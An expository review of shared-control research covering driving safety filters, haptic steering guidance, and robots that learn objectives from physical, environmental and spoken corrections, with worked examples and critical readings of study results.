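The copilots described so far change an operator's commands so that the task goes better. A safety filter changes a command only when the command would lead to danger, and then as little as possible. It needs a definition of what must not happen, but it doesn't have to work out where the operator is going.

Driving is the main application. The driver knows the destination, and a designer can list the main things to avoid, such as leaving the road or hitting another car. Both the driver and a motor can turn the steering wheel, so the machine can push on the wheel instead of overruling the driver, who can feel the push and resist it.

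### Half a second of freedom

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the obstacle is 50 m ahead, the filter can leave the driver alone for the first 10 m, which the car covers in half a second. After that, only full braking will prevent a collision (ignoring the option of steering around the obstacle), so the filter brakes whatever the driver does with the pedals. If the driver speeds up in the meantime, the filter has to act sooner.

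The spare 10 m are an example of what engineers call a safety value, V(x). Let g(x) be the safety margin in state x, here the distance to the obstacle, with a negative margin meaning that the car has already failed. V(x) is the smallest margin the car will ever have from now on if the machine drives as safely as possible. Full braking would stop the car 10 m short, so V is 10 m. In general,

V(x) = min{g(x), max V(x′)}

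where x′ is the next state and the maximum is over all possible actions. The smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest one that follows the best next action. The states with V ≥ 0 form the safe set. From each of them, at least one way of driving avoids failure indefinitely.

The simplest filter passes every command while V is positive and hands the car to an emergency policy when V reaches zero. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) calls this a last-resort filter. The filter gives the driver as much freedom as possible, but its interventions are abrupt and ignore what the driver was trying to do.

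### Braking a little earlier

Their alternative is to choose the action a that solves

minimise ‖a − u‖² subject to V(x′) ≥ γV(x)

where u is the driver's command, x′ is the state that a leads to, and γ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. The constraint is a control-barrier condition. It lets the safety value shrink at each step, but by no more than the fraction 1 − γ. A positive value can then never become negative, so the car stays in the safe set.

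In the braking example, suppose the filter runs 30 times a second. At a steady 20 m/s, V shrinks by 0.67 m per step. With γ = 0.7 it may shrink by at most 30 percent, so the filter allows the steady speed until V has fallen to 2.2 m. These are approximate times for several settings:

| Filter | Braking starts after | Further time to reach 80 percent of full braking |
|---|---|---|
| Last-resort | 0.50 s | None |
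| γ = 0 | 0.47 s | 0.03 s |
| γ = 0.7 | 0.39 s | 0.15 s |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.17 s | 0.5 s |

A higher γ makes the intervention gentler but restricts the driver earlier. Oh and colleagues found the same trade-off when they tried ten values with a software driver on a simulated racetrack. They used 0.7, which was the best compromise in that test and had also felt right when they drove the car themselves.

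For a real car, V is hard to calculate. Exact methods can handle about six continuous variables, while the racing software described the car and its surroundings with 133 numbers. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate the smallest future margin for each possible action. Training took 12.8 million steps in the simulator and more than three weeks, but needed no equations for the car's motion. To collect useful examples, the training software first drove the car at speed and then deliberately steered it into dangerous situations.

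When the researchers let the filter search all possible actions for the safe one closest to the driver's, the results were less safe because the network was not accurate enough. The filter instead checks 2,000 candidates on the straight line between the driver's command and the emergency policy's action, and picks the safe one closest to the driver's. In effect this is policy blending, with the smallest arbitration weight that passes the safety test. Unlike ordinary blending, it keeps the weight at zero as long as the driver's own command passes, and it checks the mixture itself. It should therefore reject an average of two safe paths that leads to a collision, if the network's estimate is right.

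### A test on a simulated racetrack

In the racing simulator Assetto Corsa, 83 people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a BMW around the Silverstone circuit, with a less powerful car to overtake. They drove without a filter for five minutes, then for ten minutes with the smooth filter (29 people), the last-resort filter (29) or no filter (25), and then without a filter for another five. Before the middle session, everyone was told only that they might receive help. Arrows on the screen showed how a filter was changing the steering or the pedals.

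Drivers with the smooth filter had almost no failures, and they left the track significantly less often than unassisted drivers. They also had fewer collisions, but that difference was not significant. The difference in failures between the two filters was not significant either, which is unsurprising because both used the same network to detect danger.

However, the filters felt different to drivers. The smooth filter intervened during 30.3 percent of the driving time, compared with 19.7 percent for the last-resort filter, but it changed the driver's input less, by an average of 0.184 instead of 0.305 on controls that run from −1 to 1. The car's motion was also significantly less jerky. Drivers with the smooth filter felt more in control than those with the last-resort filter, and they were more satisfied than either of the other groups. This suggests that small corrections can bother people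 less than large ones, even when the small ones are more frequent.

Oh and colleagues also conclude that the smooth filter does not reduce the sense of control compared with driving unassisted, but the evidence for this is weaker. Unassisted drivers rated their control highest. Although the difference was not significant, with groups of 25 and 29 people, a real difference smaller than about three-quarters of a standard deviation would often not be significant either.

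The study gives some support to the worry that late overrides startle people. Drivers with the last-resort filter rated it significantly less predictable than the unassisted group rated its imaginary assistant. But answers to the two predictability questions hardly agreed, so the measured jerk and the smoothness ratings are better evidence.

### Filters for ordinary roads

On a public road, the safe set changes as other people move. Earlier work on shared steering used envelopes, which are limits within which the driver may steer freely. *Parallel Autonomy in Automated Vehicles* (Schwarting, Alonso-Mora and colleagues, 2017) describes a version by Erlien, Fujita and Gerdes with one envelope for the car's stability and another for its surroundings. The controller keeps the car inside both envelopes while holding the sideways force on the front wheels as close as possible to what the driver's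 steering would produce. It assumes a constant speed, so it can steer around an obstacle but can't brake for it.

Parallel autonomy, the approach of Schwarting and colleagues, controls steering and speed together. Ten times a second, the software plans about nine seconds ahead and minimises the sum over that time of

w(t) · (deviation from the driver's command) + (1 − w(t)) · (cost of the planned path)

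The weight w(t) starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 after half a second. The software can't predict what the driver will do later, so it follows the present command closely at first and then relies on a path cost that favours smooth progress along the lane. A large constant factor on the driver's term also keeps the immediate action close to the command whenever that is safe.

The plan must also satisfy strict constraints that keep the car on the road and the probability of a collision below a set limit. The software represents each of the other vehicles as an ellipse that grows as the vehicle's future position becomes less certain. Another constraint limits the car's turning rate, which was capped at 1 radian per second in one test. In a bend with a radius of 10 m, that limits the speed to 10 m/s, so the car has to brake before a sharp corner even if the driver doesn't.

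The researchers tested the system in simulation with a real steering wheel and pedals. In 50 randomly generated left turns across traffic, they deliberately gave it commands that would have caused a crash, and no crash occurred. When a calm driver waited at the junction longer than necessary, the system left the car where it was. In another test, accounting for uncertainty in a second vehicle's movement gave the driver less freedom, because the system then blocked a merge in front of that vehicle that it otherwise allowed.

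Fifty successes are too few to rule out rare collisions. More importantly, the software had the exact positions of the road edges and other vehicles, and the researchers assumed that usable predictions of those vehicles' movements were available. The experiment therefore tested the planner but not the perception and prediction that a real car would depend on. *CARPAL* (2020) deals with uncertainty about what the driver will do next. It predicts several possible paths for the driver and estimates how useful an intervention would be before deciding whether to intervene. In risky simulated scenarios, it balanced missed dangers against unnecessary interventions better than the methods it was compared with.

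Toyota's Guardian concept applies the same idea. Toyota Research Institute (2019) described it as "blended envelope control" and compared it to a modern fighter jet, in which the pilot signals an intention with the stick and the flight computer adjusts the control surfaces thousands of times a second to keep the aircraft within safe limits. The institute acknowledged that a car is harder, because its limits depend not only on the vehicle's physics but also on what the software perceives and predicts about everything nearby.

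Its main example was a three-car crash on a Californian motorway, which one of its test cars recorded while a person was driving. When the institute recreated the crash on a test track with a soft dummy vehicle, Guardian's best option was to accelerate away, which a filter that can only brake could not have done. The announcement gives no failure rates, so it shows what Toyota was aiming for but not how well the system worked.

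Guardian may also do more than adjust a driver's commands. In a talk reported in MIT's *Driving a human-machine collaboration*, John Leonard showed it detecting that a driver was inattentive, taking over the car and later offering to return control. This is closer to traded control, and it depends on the driver being ready to resume.

### When the filter is wrong about the danger

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model of the car and the road. Suppose the road in the braking example is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 m/s². It needs 80 m to stop, so it can no longer stop before the obstacle 50 m ahead. A filter that still assumes 5 m/s² does nothing until the obstacle is 40 m away, and the car then hits it at about 14 m/s.

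A filter that assumes the worst can also intervene too early. If it assumes a wet road when the road is dry, it starts braking at 80 m instead of 40 m, which takes away two seconds in which the driver could safely have done anything. Oh and colleagues faced the same choice with the other racing car. They did not treat it as an adversary, because assuming that it might swerve at any moment would make side-by-side racing impossible. As a result, their filter can't guarantee that there will be no collisions.

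The designer of any filter has to choose between these two kinds of error, even if the filter intervenes smoothly. A wrongly detected obstacle would still make the car brake, only more gently. The driver may know that the obstacle is a plastic bag, but a strict filter can't use that knowledge.

### Two torques on one shaft

Forces on the steering wheel leave more room for the driver and the machine to disagree. In haptic shared control, both apply force to the same wheel or stick, and its position is the command sent to the vehicle. Haptic devices were the second most common kind of input in the survey by Hagenow and colleagues, used in 44 of the 195 papers.

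The machine's torque usually acts like a spring that pulls the wheel towards the angle the software prefers. If u is the angle the driver is aiming for, a is the machine's preferred angle and θ is the actual angle, the two torques are roughly

driver: k(u − θ)
machine: K(a − θ)

where k and K are the stiffness of the driver's arms and of the machine's spring. Both torques act on the same shaft, so they add. Ignoring friction and inertia, the wheel comes to rest where they cancel out:

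θ = (1 − α)u + αa, with α = K/(K + k)

This is the same blending formula, with a weight that depends on physical stiffness. Suppose the driver wants to go straight (0°), the machine's target is 20° to the left, and the stiffness is 0.6 N·m per degree for the driver and 0.2 for the machine. The machine's share is 0.25, so the wheel settles at 5° to the left and the driver feels a pull of 3 N·m. If the driver tenses up and triples the stiffness of their arms, the machine's share falls to 0.1 and the wheel moves back to 2°. If the driver lets go, the machine steers alone and the wheel turns to 20°.

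When a computer does the blending, the driver's hands stay at u while the vehicle follows a different command, and the driver can only infer the machine's share from how the vehicle moves. If the machine instead applies forces to the wheel, the driver feels the disagreement and can change that share by gripping harder. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, argue that this approach meets several long-standing guidelines for automation by keeping the person in control, providing continuous feedback and allowing responses by reflex as well as by conscious decision.

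Adding forces to a stick is not enough by itself. Abbink and colleagues describe an aircraft control in which the pilot feels the autopilot's actions as disturbances and has to hold the stick in the centre to let them through. Any movement the pilot makes adds to the autopilot's command. They argue that the pilot can't easily tell what the autopilot is contributing, and so struggles to know when and how to disagree.

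The designer has to choose the stiffness K. A stiff spring follows the software's path accurately but is hard to overpower, and a weak one gives little help. Most of the studies Abbink and colleagues reviewed seem to have set K by trial and error. Limiting the torque is another safeguard. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) used a motor that could produce 70 N·m but capped the guidance at 5 N·m so that the driver could always overrule it.

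How much authority stiffness gives the machine depends on the control. A very stiff steering wheel amounts to an autopilot, because the spring can turn it in either direction. Abbink and colleagues also built an accelerator pedal that becomes stiffer as the car gets closer to the one in front, but even a very stiff pedal only stops the driver from accelerating.

### A horse with a loose or a tight rein

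Much of the thinking about how an operator can feel what a machine is about to do goes back to a comparison with riding a horse. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams and colleagues, 2003) was a response to a problem in airliners. Automation had reduced the pilots' physical work but left them watching displays, and they often asked what the aircraft was doing.

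They asked readers to imagine cycling through a crowded park while trying to read a map. The cyclist has to keep stopping. A rider on a horse can look at the map because the horse avoids trees and people by itself, and the rider still feels where it is going through the reins and saddle. If the horse is unsure, it slows down and tries to get the rider's attention. The rider can loosen the reins to let the horse choose much of the path, or tighten them to direct it closely.

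Flemisch and colleagues proposed controlling a vehicle with a stick or similar device that has active force feedback. A firm grip might shift the vehicle from loose to tight rein. They left open whether these should be two separate modes or the ends of a continuous range. They also noted that riding a horse takes substantial training and that riders must stay vigilant even on routine rides.

Ken Goodrich, a co-author, later worked on a version in a flight simulator. The stick was stiff around the automation's preferred position with a loose rein and softer with a tight one. If the pilot kept up a firm input, the system switched to the tight rein, and it could later offer to switch back. When Abbink and colleagues reviewed the idea in 2011, researchers had published few experiments on it, so the idea was influential mainly as a design principle.

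### When the guidance leads towards an obstacle

Guidance measurably helps when the driver and the machine agree. In a 2005 experiment by Paul Griffiths and Brent Gillespie, a virtual spring on the wheel improved lane-following by at least 30 percent and reduced the need to look at the road by about 29 percent. But when the researchers put objects in the middle of the spring's path, drivers worked harder and hit more objects than they did without guidance. They had to steer around the objects while also resisting the force of the spring.

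Abbink and colleagues describe two ways to reduce this conflict. For lane changes, their system switched its target to the other lane when the surroundings allowed it and the driver pushed the wheel hard enough. This felt to the driver like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the indicator made the hill less steep. The lane-keeping benefits remained, and drivers could change lanes with little effort.

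For a sudden obstacle, their group reduced the wheel's stiffness around the angle that would lead straight into it. In very urgent cases the stiffness became negative, so a wheel pointing at the obstacle tended to turn away to whichever side the driver had started to choose. This addresses Trautman's case of two safe paths that average to a collision, because the force pushes the driver away from the average. In a driving simulator, the system reduced crashes and steering effort, and drivers responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner than without it, which at 20 m/s is at least 2 m of road.

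Both solutions require the software to notice the obstacle or the open lane, but Abbink and colleagues point out that most experiments assumed the automation was perfect.

### Loosening the grip

Steering assistance that works well may leave drivers less prepared for when it stops. *Effect of Adaptive and Fixed Shared Steering Control on Distracted Driver Behavior* (2021) compared steering with no guidance, with guidance of fixed strength, and with guidance that adapted to the driver's forearm muscle activity. Adaptive guidance gave both attentive and distracted drivers the lowest workload and the lowest risk of leaving the lane. With fixed guidance, however, distracted drivers tended to loosen their grip and follow the wheel.

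In the two-spring picture, a looser grip reduces k, so the machine's share grows although the designer has changed nothing. This helps when the guidance is right, and these drivers completed a double lane change relatively quickly. The risk is that if the guidance is wrong or switches off, the driver has to notice the problem and tighten their grip again. *Modeling and analysis of driver behavior under shared control* (2020) notes that drivers can also experience opposing torque as an intrusion.

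The racing study directly tested what happened when the filter was removed. In the last five minutes, when everyone drove alone, lap times got worse in both groups that had used a filter, while the unassisted group continued to improve. Some slowing was expected because the filter had been preventing time-consuming accidents. It is fairer to compare the groups within the final session, when drivers who had used a filter were slightly slower than those who had practised without one. This difference was not significant, and ten minutes of help is too little to show what happens over months.

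Abbink and colleagues expected that feeling the machine's actions through haptic guidance would help drivers keep their skills and notice errors, but said that nobody had yet shown this. Most studies compared guidance with manual driving instead of with full automation, and few looked at trust, dependence or skill over long periods. More than a decade later, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) still treated the question as a debate in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*.

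### Showing intent through resistance

Resistance can also show a robot's operator the machine's intended direction. *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with ordinary blending and adds a force that depends on the direction in which the operator steers. The robot responds readily when the operator steers in its intended direction and sluggishly otherwise. The operator can see the difference in the robot's movement, so the method works even with an ordinary game controller.

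The system has two modes, depending on its confidence in the predicted goal. When confidence is low, it only resists movement. The resisting force is

F = 10(2 − d cos φ)v

in newtons, where v is the speed of the robot's hand in metres per second, φ is the angle between the operator's direction and the robot's, and d grows from 0 to 2 with confidence. If d is 1 and the hand moves at 0.1 m/s, the resistance is 1 N in the direction the robot prefers, 2 N at right angles to it and 3 N in the opposite direction. An operator who moves the wrong way feels or sees some drag, but the robot doesn't pull towards a goal it is unsure about.

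Above a confidence threshold, the system adds an active pull towards the blended command, and the pull is stronger when the operator steers in the robot's preferred direction. This difference between directions resets to zero at the threshold, so the operator briefly loses the cue just as the system becomes confident enough to guide. A similar force discourages arm positions in which the robot could not move in some directions.

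Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, used the arm to grasp stationery on a desk. In some trials they aimed for one object throughout, and in others they switched objects when they heard a sound, sometimes more than once. With the added force, they finished significantly faster than with either blending alone or direct teleoperation, and their commands agreed more closely with the robot's. Blending alone did not noticeably improve agreement, and when people switched back and forth between objects, agreement was worse than with no assistance. Ten of the 12 preferred the version with the added force.

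Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to better communication, and participants did report that they could perceive and understand the robot's cues. But the force also helps to move the arm, and the researchers did not test an equally strong force that was the same in every direction, so some of the gain in speed may come from that help. Closer agreement is also ambiguous, because an operator may follow the robot after understanding its intention or because moving in other directions takes more effort.

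## Reading a correction as a statement of what the person wants

In haptic shared control, a push on the wheel changes the vehicle's path only while the driver keeps pushing. Most robot arms that people can move by hand work the same way. They usually use impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected it to its planned path. The arm gives way when someone pushes it and returns to the path when they let go.

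Suppose such an arm is carrying a mug from a cabinet to a table, and its owner thinks the mug is so high that it would break if it fell. The owner can push the arm down, but has to keep pushing until the mug reaches the table. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, argued that this wastes information. The planned path was the best one according to the robot's objective, so a person who pushes the arm off it is showing that the objective is wrong. Their robot treats the push as evidence about the right objective, revises its own objective and replans.

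Javdani and colleagues had already used an operator's inputs to infer which object the person wanted, the only unknown in their problem. Learning from corrections involves inferring how the person wants the task done.

### From a push to a new plan

The robot gives each path ξ a score:

R(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ)

Φ(ξ) is a list of features, each totaled along the path, such as the cup's height above the table or its closeness to a laptop. θ is the list of weights on those features. The designer chooses the features, but only the person knows the right weights.

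In principle this is a POMDP with θ as the hidden part of the state. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021), the fuller account of the method, simplifies the problem so that the arm can react during the movement. It uses hindsight optimisation and keeps only the most probable value of θ instead of a full belief.

When the arm senses a push u, the software first estimates the path the person would have preferred. It deforms the planned path ξᵣ into

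ξₕ = ξᵣ + μA⁻¹u

where μ sets the size of the change and the matrix A links each point to its neighbours. The effect is like pulling on an elastic band with fixed ends. The software then compares the features of the two paths and updates the weights:

new θ = θ + η(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ))

If a feature is higher on the person's path than on the robot's, its weight goes up. This rule follows from two assumptions. The first is the maximum-entropy model that Dragan and Srinivasa used, in which a correction is more likely the more it improves the score under the person's own weights. The second is that the right weights follow a normal distribution around the current estimate, with variance η. Under these assumptions, the formula gives the most probable weights, and η acts as a learning rate.

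Finally, the robot plans the best path under the new weights and follows it with the same springy control as before. It replans from the start of the task, not from the arm's current position. Otherwise the plan would always pass through wherever the person had pushed the arm, so the person would feel no resistance to show where the robot planned to go.

Suppose a cup starts 40 cm above the table and the robot plans to lower it in a straight line, through heights of 30, 20 and 10 cm. The one adjustable feature is the sum of these three heights, 60 cm, and its weight starts at zero. The planner also subtracts the squares of the height changes between neighbouring points, which is why it chose a straight line. At the first point the person pushes the cup down by 6 cm. The elastic-band rule lowers the next two points by 4 and 2 cm, so the sum falls to 48 cm. With η = 2/3, the new weight is

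0 + 2/3 × (48 − 60) = −8

Height now counts against a path, and the best path sags below the straight line:

| | First point | Second point | Third point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 30 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm |
| Plan deformed by the push | 24 cm | 16 cm | 8 cm |
| New plan after learning | 24 cm | 12 cm | 4 cm |

An ordinary compliant arm would return to the path in the first row. A robot that kept the deformed path would follow the second row, in which the effect of the push fades. The learning robot stays lower for the rest of the path because its software treats the push as a correction to height in general. Doubling the learning rate would make the weight −16 and put the third point 2 cm below the tabletop, unless a separate rule against collisions prevented it.

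Losey and colleagues compared the last two options in a simulation in which a robot had to learn not to carry coffee over a laptop. The robot that learned from corrections followed the desired path by itself after four of them. When the robot only deformed its path, the simulated person had to make more corrections and use more effort.

### Ten people and a seven-joint arm

Bajcsy and colleagues then tested the method on a seven-joint Kinova arm with ten people, all with technical backgrounds. The arm carried a cup along a 15-second path with one fault: it tilted the cup, held it too high or passed over a laptop. Participants saw the faulty path and the desired one, then tried to correct the arm while intervening as little as possible. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with an impedance controller.

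Learning significantly reduced the force participants used, the time they spent pushing and the remaining error. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the learning robot 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the impedance controller. But they did not find the learning robot more predictable (4.7 compared with 4.9). One participant said that after a hard push the robot would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode".

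These are large effects for ten people, but the test favoured learning. In each task the robot had only one weight to learn, which the researchers had deliberately set wrong, so a push could only mean that this weight needed to change.

### A push that also tilts the cup

When the robot has several weights to learn, a push becomes ambiguous. A person who pushes a seven-joint arm down will often tilt the cup a little as well. If the push changes the height feature by 0.3 and the tilt feature by 0.1, on comparable scales, the rule above changes both weights. The robot then starts to plan motions that tilt the cup, and the person has to correct a tilt they never meant to teach.

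Losey and colleagues address this by assuming that a person intends to change only one feature at any moment. The software updates the weight of the feature that changed most, here height, and ignores the rest. The person can still correct the tilt a moment later. In simulations of a clumsy person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body while lowering it, this reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two rules gave identical results.

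Twelve people then tried both rules on the real arm. In one task, the cup was too high and tilted, and the one-feature rule's final weights were significantly closer to the right ones than the full update's. In the other task, only the height was wrong. The one-feature rule kept the cup closer to upright, as intended, but learned the height significantly less accurately than the full update did, possibly because when a push changes the tilt more than the height, the rule discards everything the push conveyed about height.

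In both tasks, the one-feature rule caused fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. They knew which rule was active, which may have influenced their ratings. The rule did not significantly change the total force or time they spent on corrections, so its benefit was in what the robot learned.

### Corrections that make sense only together

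A person sometimes has to make one thing worse to correct another. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) had two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm in the right direction but squeezes or stretches the bag, and a second push on the other arm restores the bag's shape. A robot that interprets each push separately will learn from the first one that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

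Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of K corrections under each possible set of weights:

D(θ) = Σ dᴷ⁻ᵗ R(ξₜ) − c Σ‖uₜ‖²

Here ξₜ is the path after correction t, d is a factor that gives older corrections less weight, and c is the penalty for effort. The likelihood of the sequence is exp(D(θ) − D\*(θ)), where D\*(θ) is the highest score that any K corrections could have achieved under the weights θ. Comparing with D\* solves the problem because, if even the best possible pair of pushes would squeeze the bag a little, a little squeezing is no evidence that the person doesn't care about its shape. Finding D\* is slow, but the software can calculate it for many values of θ before the task starts.

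Nine people each corrected the two arms in five trials, and the software chose among three possible objectives. It chose correctly in 82 percent of trials when it used the sequence of pushes, and in 53 percent when it used only the final path. Treating the pushes as independent gave 31 percent, about the rate expected from guessing. In an online navigation task with 15 people, the final path was nearly as informative as the sequence with one robot to correct, but much less so with two. The sequence therefore matters most when the person can't fully fix the problem. Three candidate objectives are very few, though, and the method would need many more calculations in advance to cover a realistic range.

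### When no known feature explains the push

All of these rules assume that the designer's list of features includes what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot whose features include height but not tilt. When a person turns the cup upright, the hand also moves up or down a little. The ordinary update takes that movement as evidence of the height the person wants, and the robot's path begins to swing up and down.

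Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to change the feature in question. As an earlier paper, *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), puts the principle, if an easier push would have made the same change, the person probably meant to correct something else. The measure is

β = k / 2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)

where u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the feature by the same amount, k is the number of directions of control and λ is the cost of effort. Zurek and colleagues later used a similar β to detect missing goals.

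Suppose a person pushes with 3 newtons downward and 4 newtons sideways. A push of 3 newtons straight down would have lowered the cup just as much, so the difference in the formula is (3² + 4²) − 3² = 16. With only 1 newton sideways, the difference would be (3² + 1²) − 3² = 1, and β would be 16 times higher. The software uses β to estimate the probability that the known feature explains the push, and it shrinks the update more when that probability is lower. The researchers calibrated this estimate with recorded pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct.

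Another 12 people then corrected the arm with and without this check. When the feature was missing from the robot's list, the check brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the desired behaviour, and participants noticed less unintended learning. When the feature was on the list, the check made no significant difference. Participants did not feel that the robot understood them better overall, which makes sense because rejecting a wrong lesson doesn't teach the robot what the person wants.

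The check can fail in both directions. In a related experiment, people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for. From one starting position, some of their paths also stayed well away from a laptop, and the software assigned high confidence to the wrong explanation, that they were protecting the laptop. In another case, the robot had the right feature, but people didn't behave as the formula predicted. The mathematically best way to keep a cup close to the table is to lower it immediately and then move it across. Most people lowered it gradually, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt, and the software could identify what they wanted only by combining all 12 demonstrations.

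Bobu and colleagues suggest that when none of a robot's features explains a correction, the robot could either stop and ask or ignore the correction and carry on. The second option is uncomfortable because the robot would then disobey whenever the designer had left out the relevant feature.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

The robot can also learn the missing feature. In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), the person moves the arm from places where the feature is strong to places where it is weak, for instance from directly above a laptop to well away from it. A neural network learns a quantity that falls along each movement. But the movement also changes the arm's posture and its distance from everything else on the table, so the network could learn one of these instead of the feature the person meant.

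*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, October 2026) proposes keeping the robot's motion fixed and letting the person change the scene. In a virtual copy of the room, the robot repeats its movement while the person drags a laptop away until the movement is acceptable. The robot's posture and path stay the same, so only the laptop's position can explain why the movement became acceptable. The person can also alter an object, for example by swapping an empty cup for a full one, a change that pushing the robot's arm could not express.

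In the clearest test, the robot had to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When the training data consisted of arm movements, every model learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the data consisted of edits that moved only the laptop, the model that was given precalculated relations between the robot's hand and each object, such as distance and type, learned approximately the right rule. Two others, which had to work out the relations themselves, learned to avoid too wide an area.

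The models' ranking reversed in a third scenario, where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. The training data were again arm movements, some marked as showing no preference. The two more flexible models learned almost perfectly that a closed cup was harmless, while the model with precalculated relations did worse. The researchers produced all the training examples themselves and have not yet tested whether other people would find it natural to correct a robot by rearranging the room.

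### What one sentence can fix

A person can remove the ambiguity more directly by saying something like "keep it lower" while pushing. QuickLAP, a system cited in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026), uses the person's words to identify which features matter and whether to raise or lower their weights.

Kwon and colleagues themselves studied a simpler use of language, which infers nothing about the person's objective. They wanted to know which failures of a VLA a single sentence could repair without retraining. They ran two such models on 90 simulated household tasks outside their training data and sorted the failures into four types:

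| Type of failure | Example | Share of failing instructions, in the two models |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood task | Takes the wrong one of several identical bowls | 47% and 50% |
| Wrong object perceived | Takes a can instead of the milk | 25% and 22% |
| Inaccurate movement | Reaches the right object but grasps too high | 23% and 22% |
| Abandoned plan | Completes the first step and stops | 5% and 7% |

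The method addresses only inaccurate movement. A person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model translates the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window. The software then adds a small extra movement to the VLA's own action during that window and leaves everything else to the VLA.

They tested this on a real arm after moving its base, which made the VLA miss its grasps. With one corrective sentence for each failing run of ten trials, successes rose from 10 to 30 out of 30 trials in each of two conditions with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 out of 30 with a new object. Each sentence took 40 to 80 seconds to write. Folding a shirt and stacking boxes failed in all 30 trials with or without a correction, because the VLA never got past the first step.

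In simulation, the corrections turned 65 of 139 failures into successes on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on new ones. These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers repeated only the failed attempts and did not test a second try without a correction. Repeating only failures could also hide harm to attempts that would have succeeded. When the researchers applied one correction to all 50 attempts at putting a mug in a microwave, five of the nine failures became successes, but eight of the 41 successes became failures.

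GPT-5 mini, given the same videos and a simple prompt, wrote corrections in the same format but rescued no failures in up to ten attempts. This doesn't rule out better automatic corrections from another model or prompt. Kwon and colleagues doubt that a stronger model alone would be enough, because GPT-6 Astra still makes errors in lift height and timing when it controls a robot directly, even on tasks it appears to understand. The researchers wrote the successful sentences themselves, knowing how the system would translate them.

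### From a takeover to a reusable rule

In Kwon's system, the sentence is tied to one task and one layout. OopsieRecover, introduced in *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, November 2026), is meant to extract the reason behind a correction so that it also applies elsewhere. When a VLA is about to fail, a person takes over, steers the robot out of trouble and describes the problem, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The recording shows when the person became concerned and what they did, and the description indicates what mattered.

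A vision-language model then identifies the relevant objects or parts, such as the mug and the plate, and writes a rule in the form of a cost:

C = gate × (correction + λ · task)

The gate is 1 when the rule applies, such as while the robot is placing the mug, and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the fault, here the tilt of the mug, and the task term keeps the robot from avoiding the fault by neglecting the task.

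The software checks the proposed rule against the recording. The cost must be higher just before the person took over than while they were steering, and it must be high enough at some point before the takeover to trigger the rule. If either check fails, the model revises the rule. If the person has made several corrections of the same kind, one rule has to fit them all. Later, when the rule triggers, the software takes several possible movements from the unchanged VLA, predicts where each would move the objects and picks the one with the lowest cost.

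Bahety and colleagues compared this with training the VLA to imitate the person's actions during the same takeovers. In simulation, with five to eight corrections per task, imitation helped when the scene was identical to the one where the person had intervened, but not when the objects or the room changed. OopsieRecover worked in all three cases. On a task with a coffee mug, it succeeded in 84 percent of 25 test scenes after eight corrections, while imitation succeeded in 28 percent with at least as many. On a real arm, with three to six corrections per task, it completed 61.0 percent of the steps, against 35.1 percent for the next best method. Its lead over the uncorrected VLA was significant when the variation was greater, but not when objects had only moved within a familiar scene.

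In another test, the researchers derived a rule about a coffee machine's steam handle from a single correction, then steered the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes. The rule triggered and prevented a collision every time, though ten successes in ten trials are still consistent with a true success rate of about 74 percent.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of inference, because OopsieRecover also received a description that the imitating model did not. Two other baselines partly address this, showing that neither language nor imitation was enough here. One used language to relabel the actions before each takeover, then trained on them, and generally did worse than plain imitation. The other generated costs from the task description without any corrections and failed to generalise. In simulation, OopsieRecover also had the advantage of predicting movements with the simulator's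 own physics.

### When a correction should be copied

Inferring the reason for a correction generalises better than copying the movement when the reason applies in more situations. "Don't hit the steam handle" is valid in any kitchen with such a machine, but the path that avoided the handle is useful only from nearly the same position. A copied correction therefore helps only when the same failure recurs in nearly the same way. In Kwon's simulations, one sentence of correction fixed nine of ten failures on a drawer task where the robot always got stuck at the same point. Corrections helped least on another task, where the robot failed differently each time.

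But some corrections have no reason worth generalising. When Kwon's team moved the robot's base, the VLA missed its grasps, and the sentences they wrote compensated for that error rather than expressing a general preference about how the robot should grasp. Similarly, participants in Javdani's feeding study pushed the fork sideways because the camera had misjudged the position of the food. A robot that learned objectives from those pushes might infer that the participants liked to keep the fork away from the cup on that side of the plate. The efficiency check might not catch the mistake, because a straight push away from the cup is a very efficient way to increase the distance from it.

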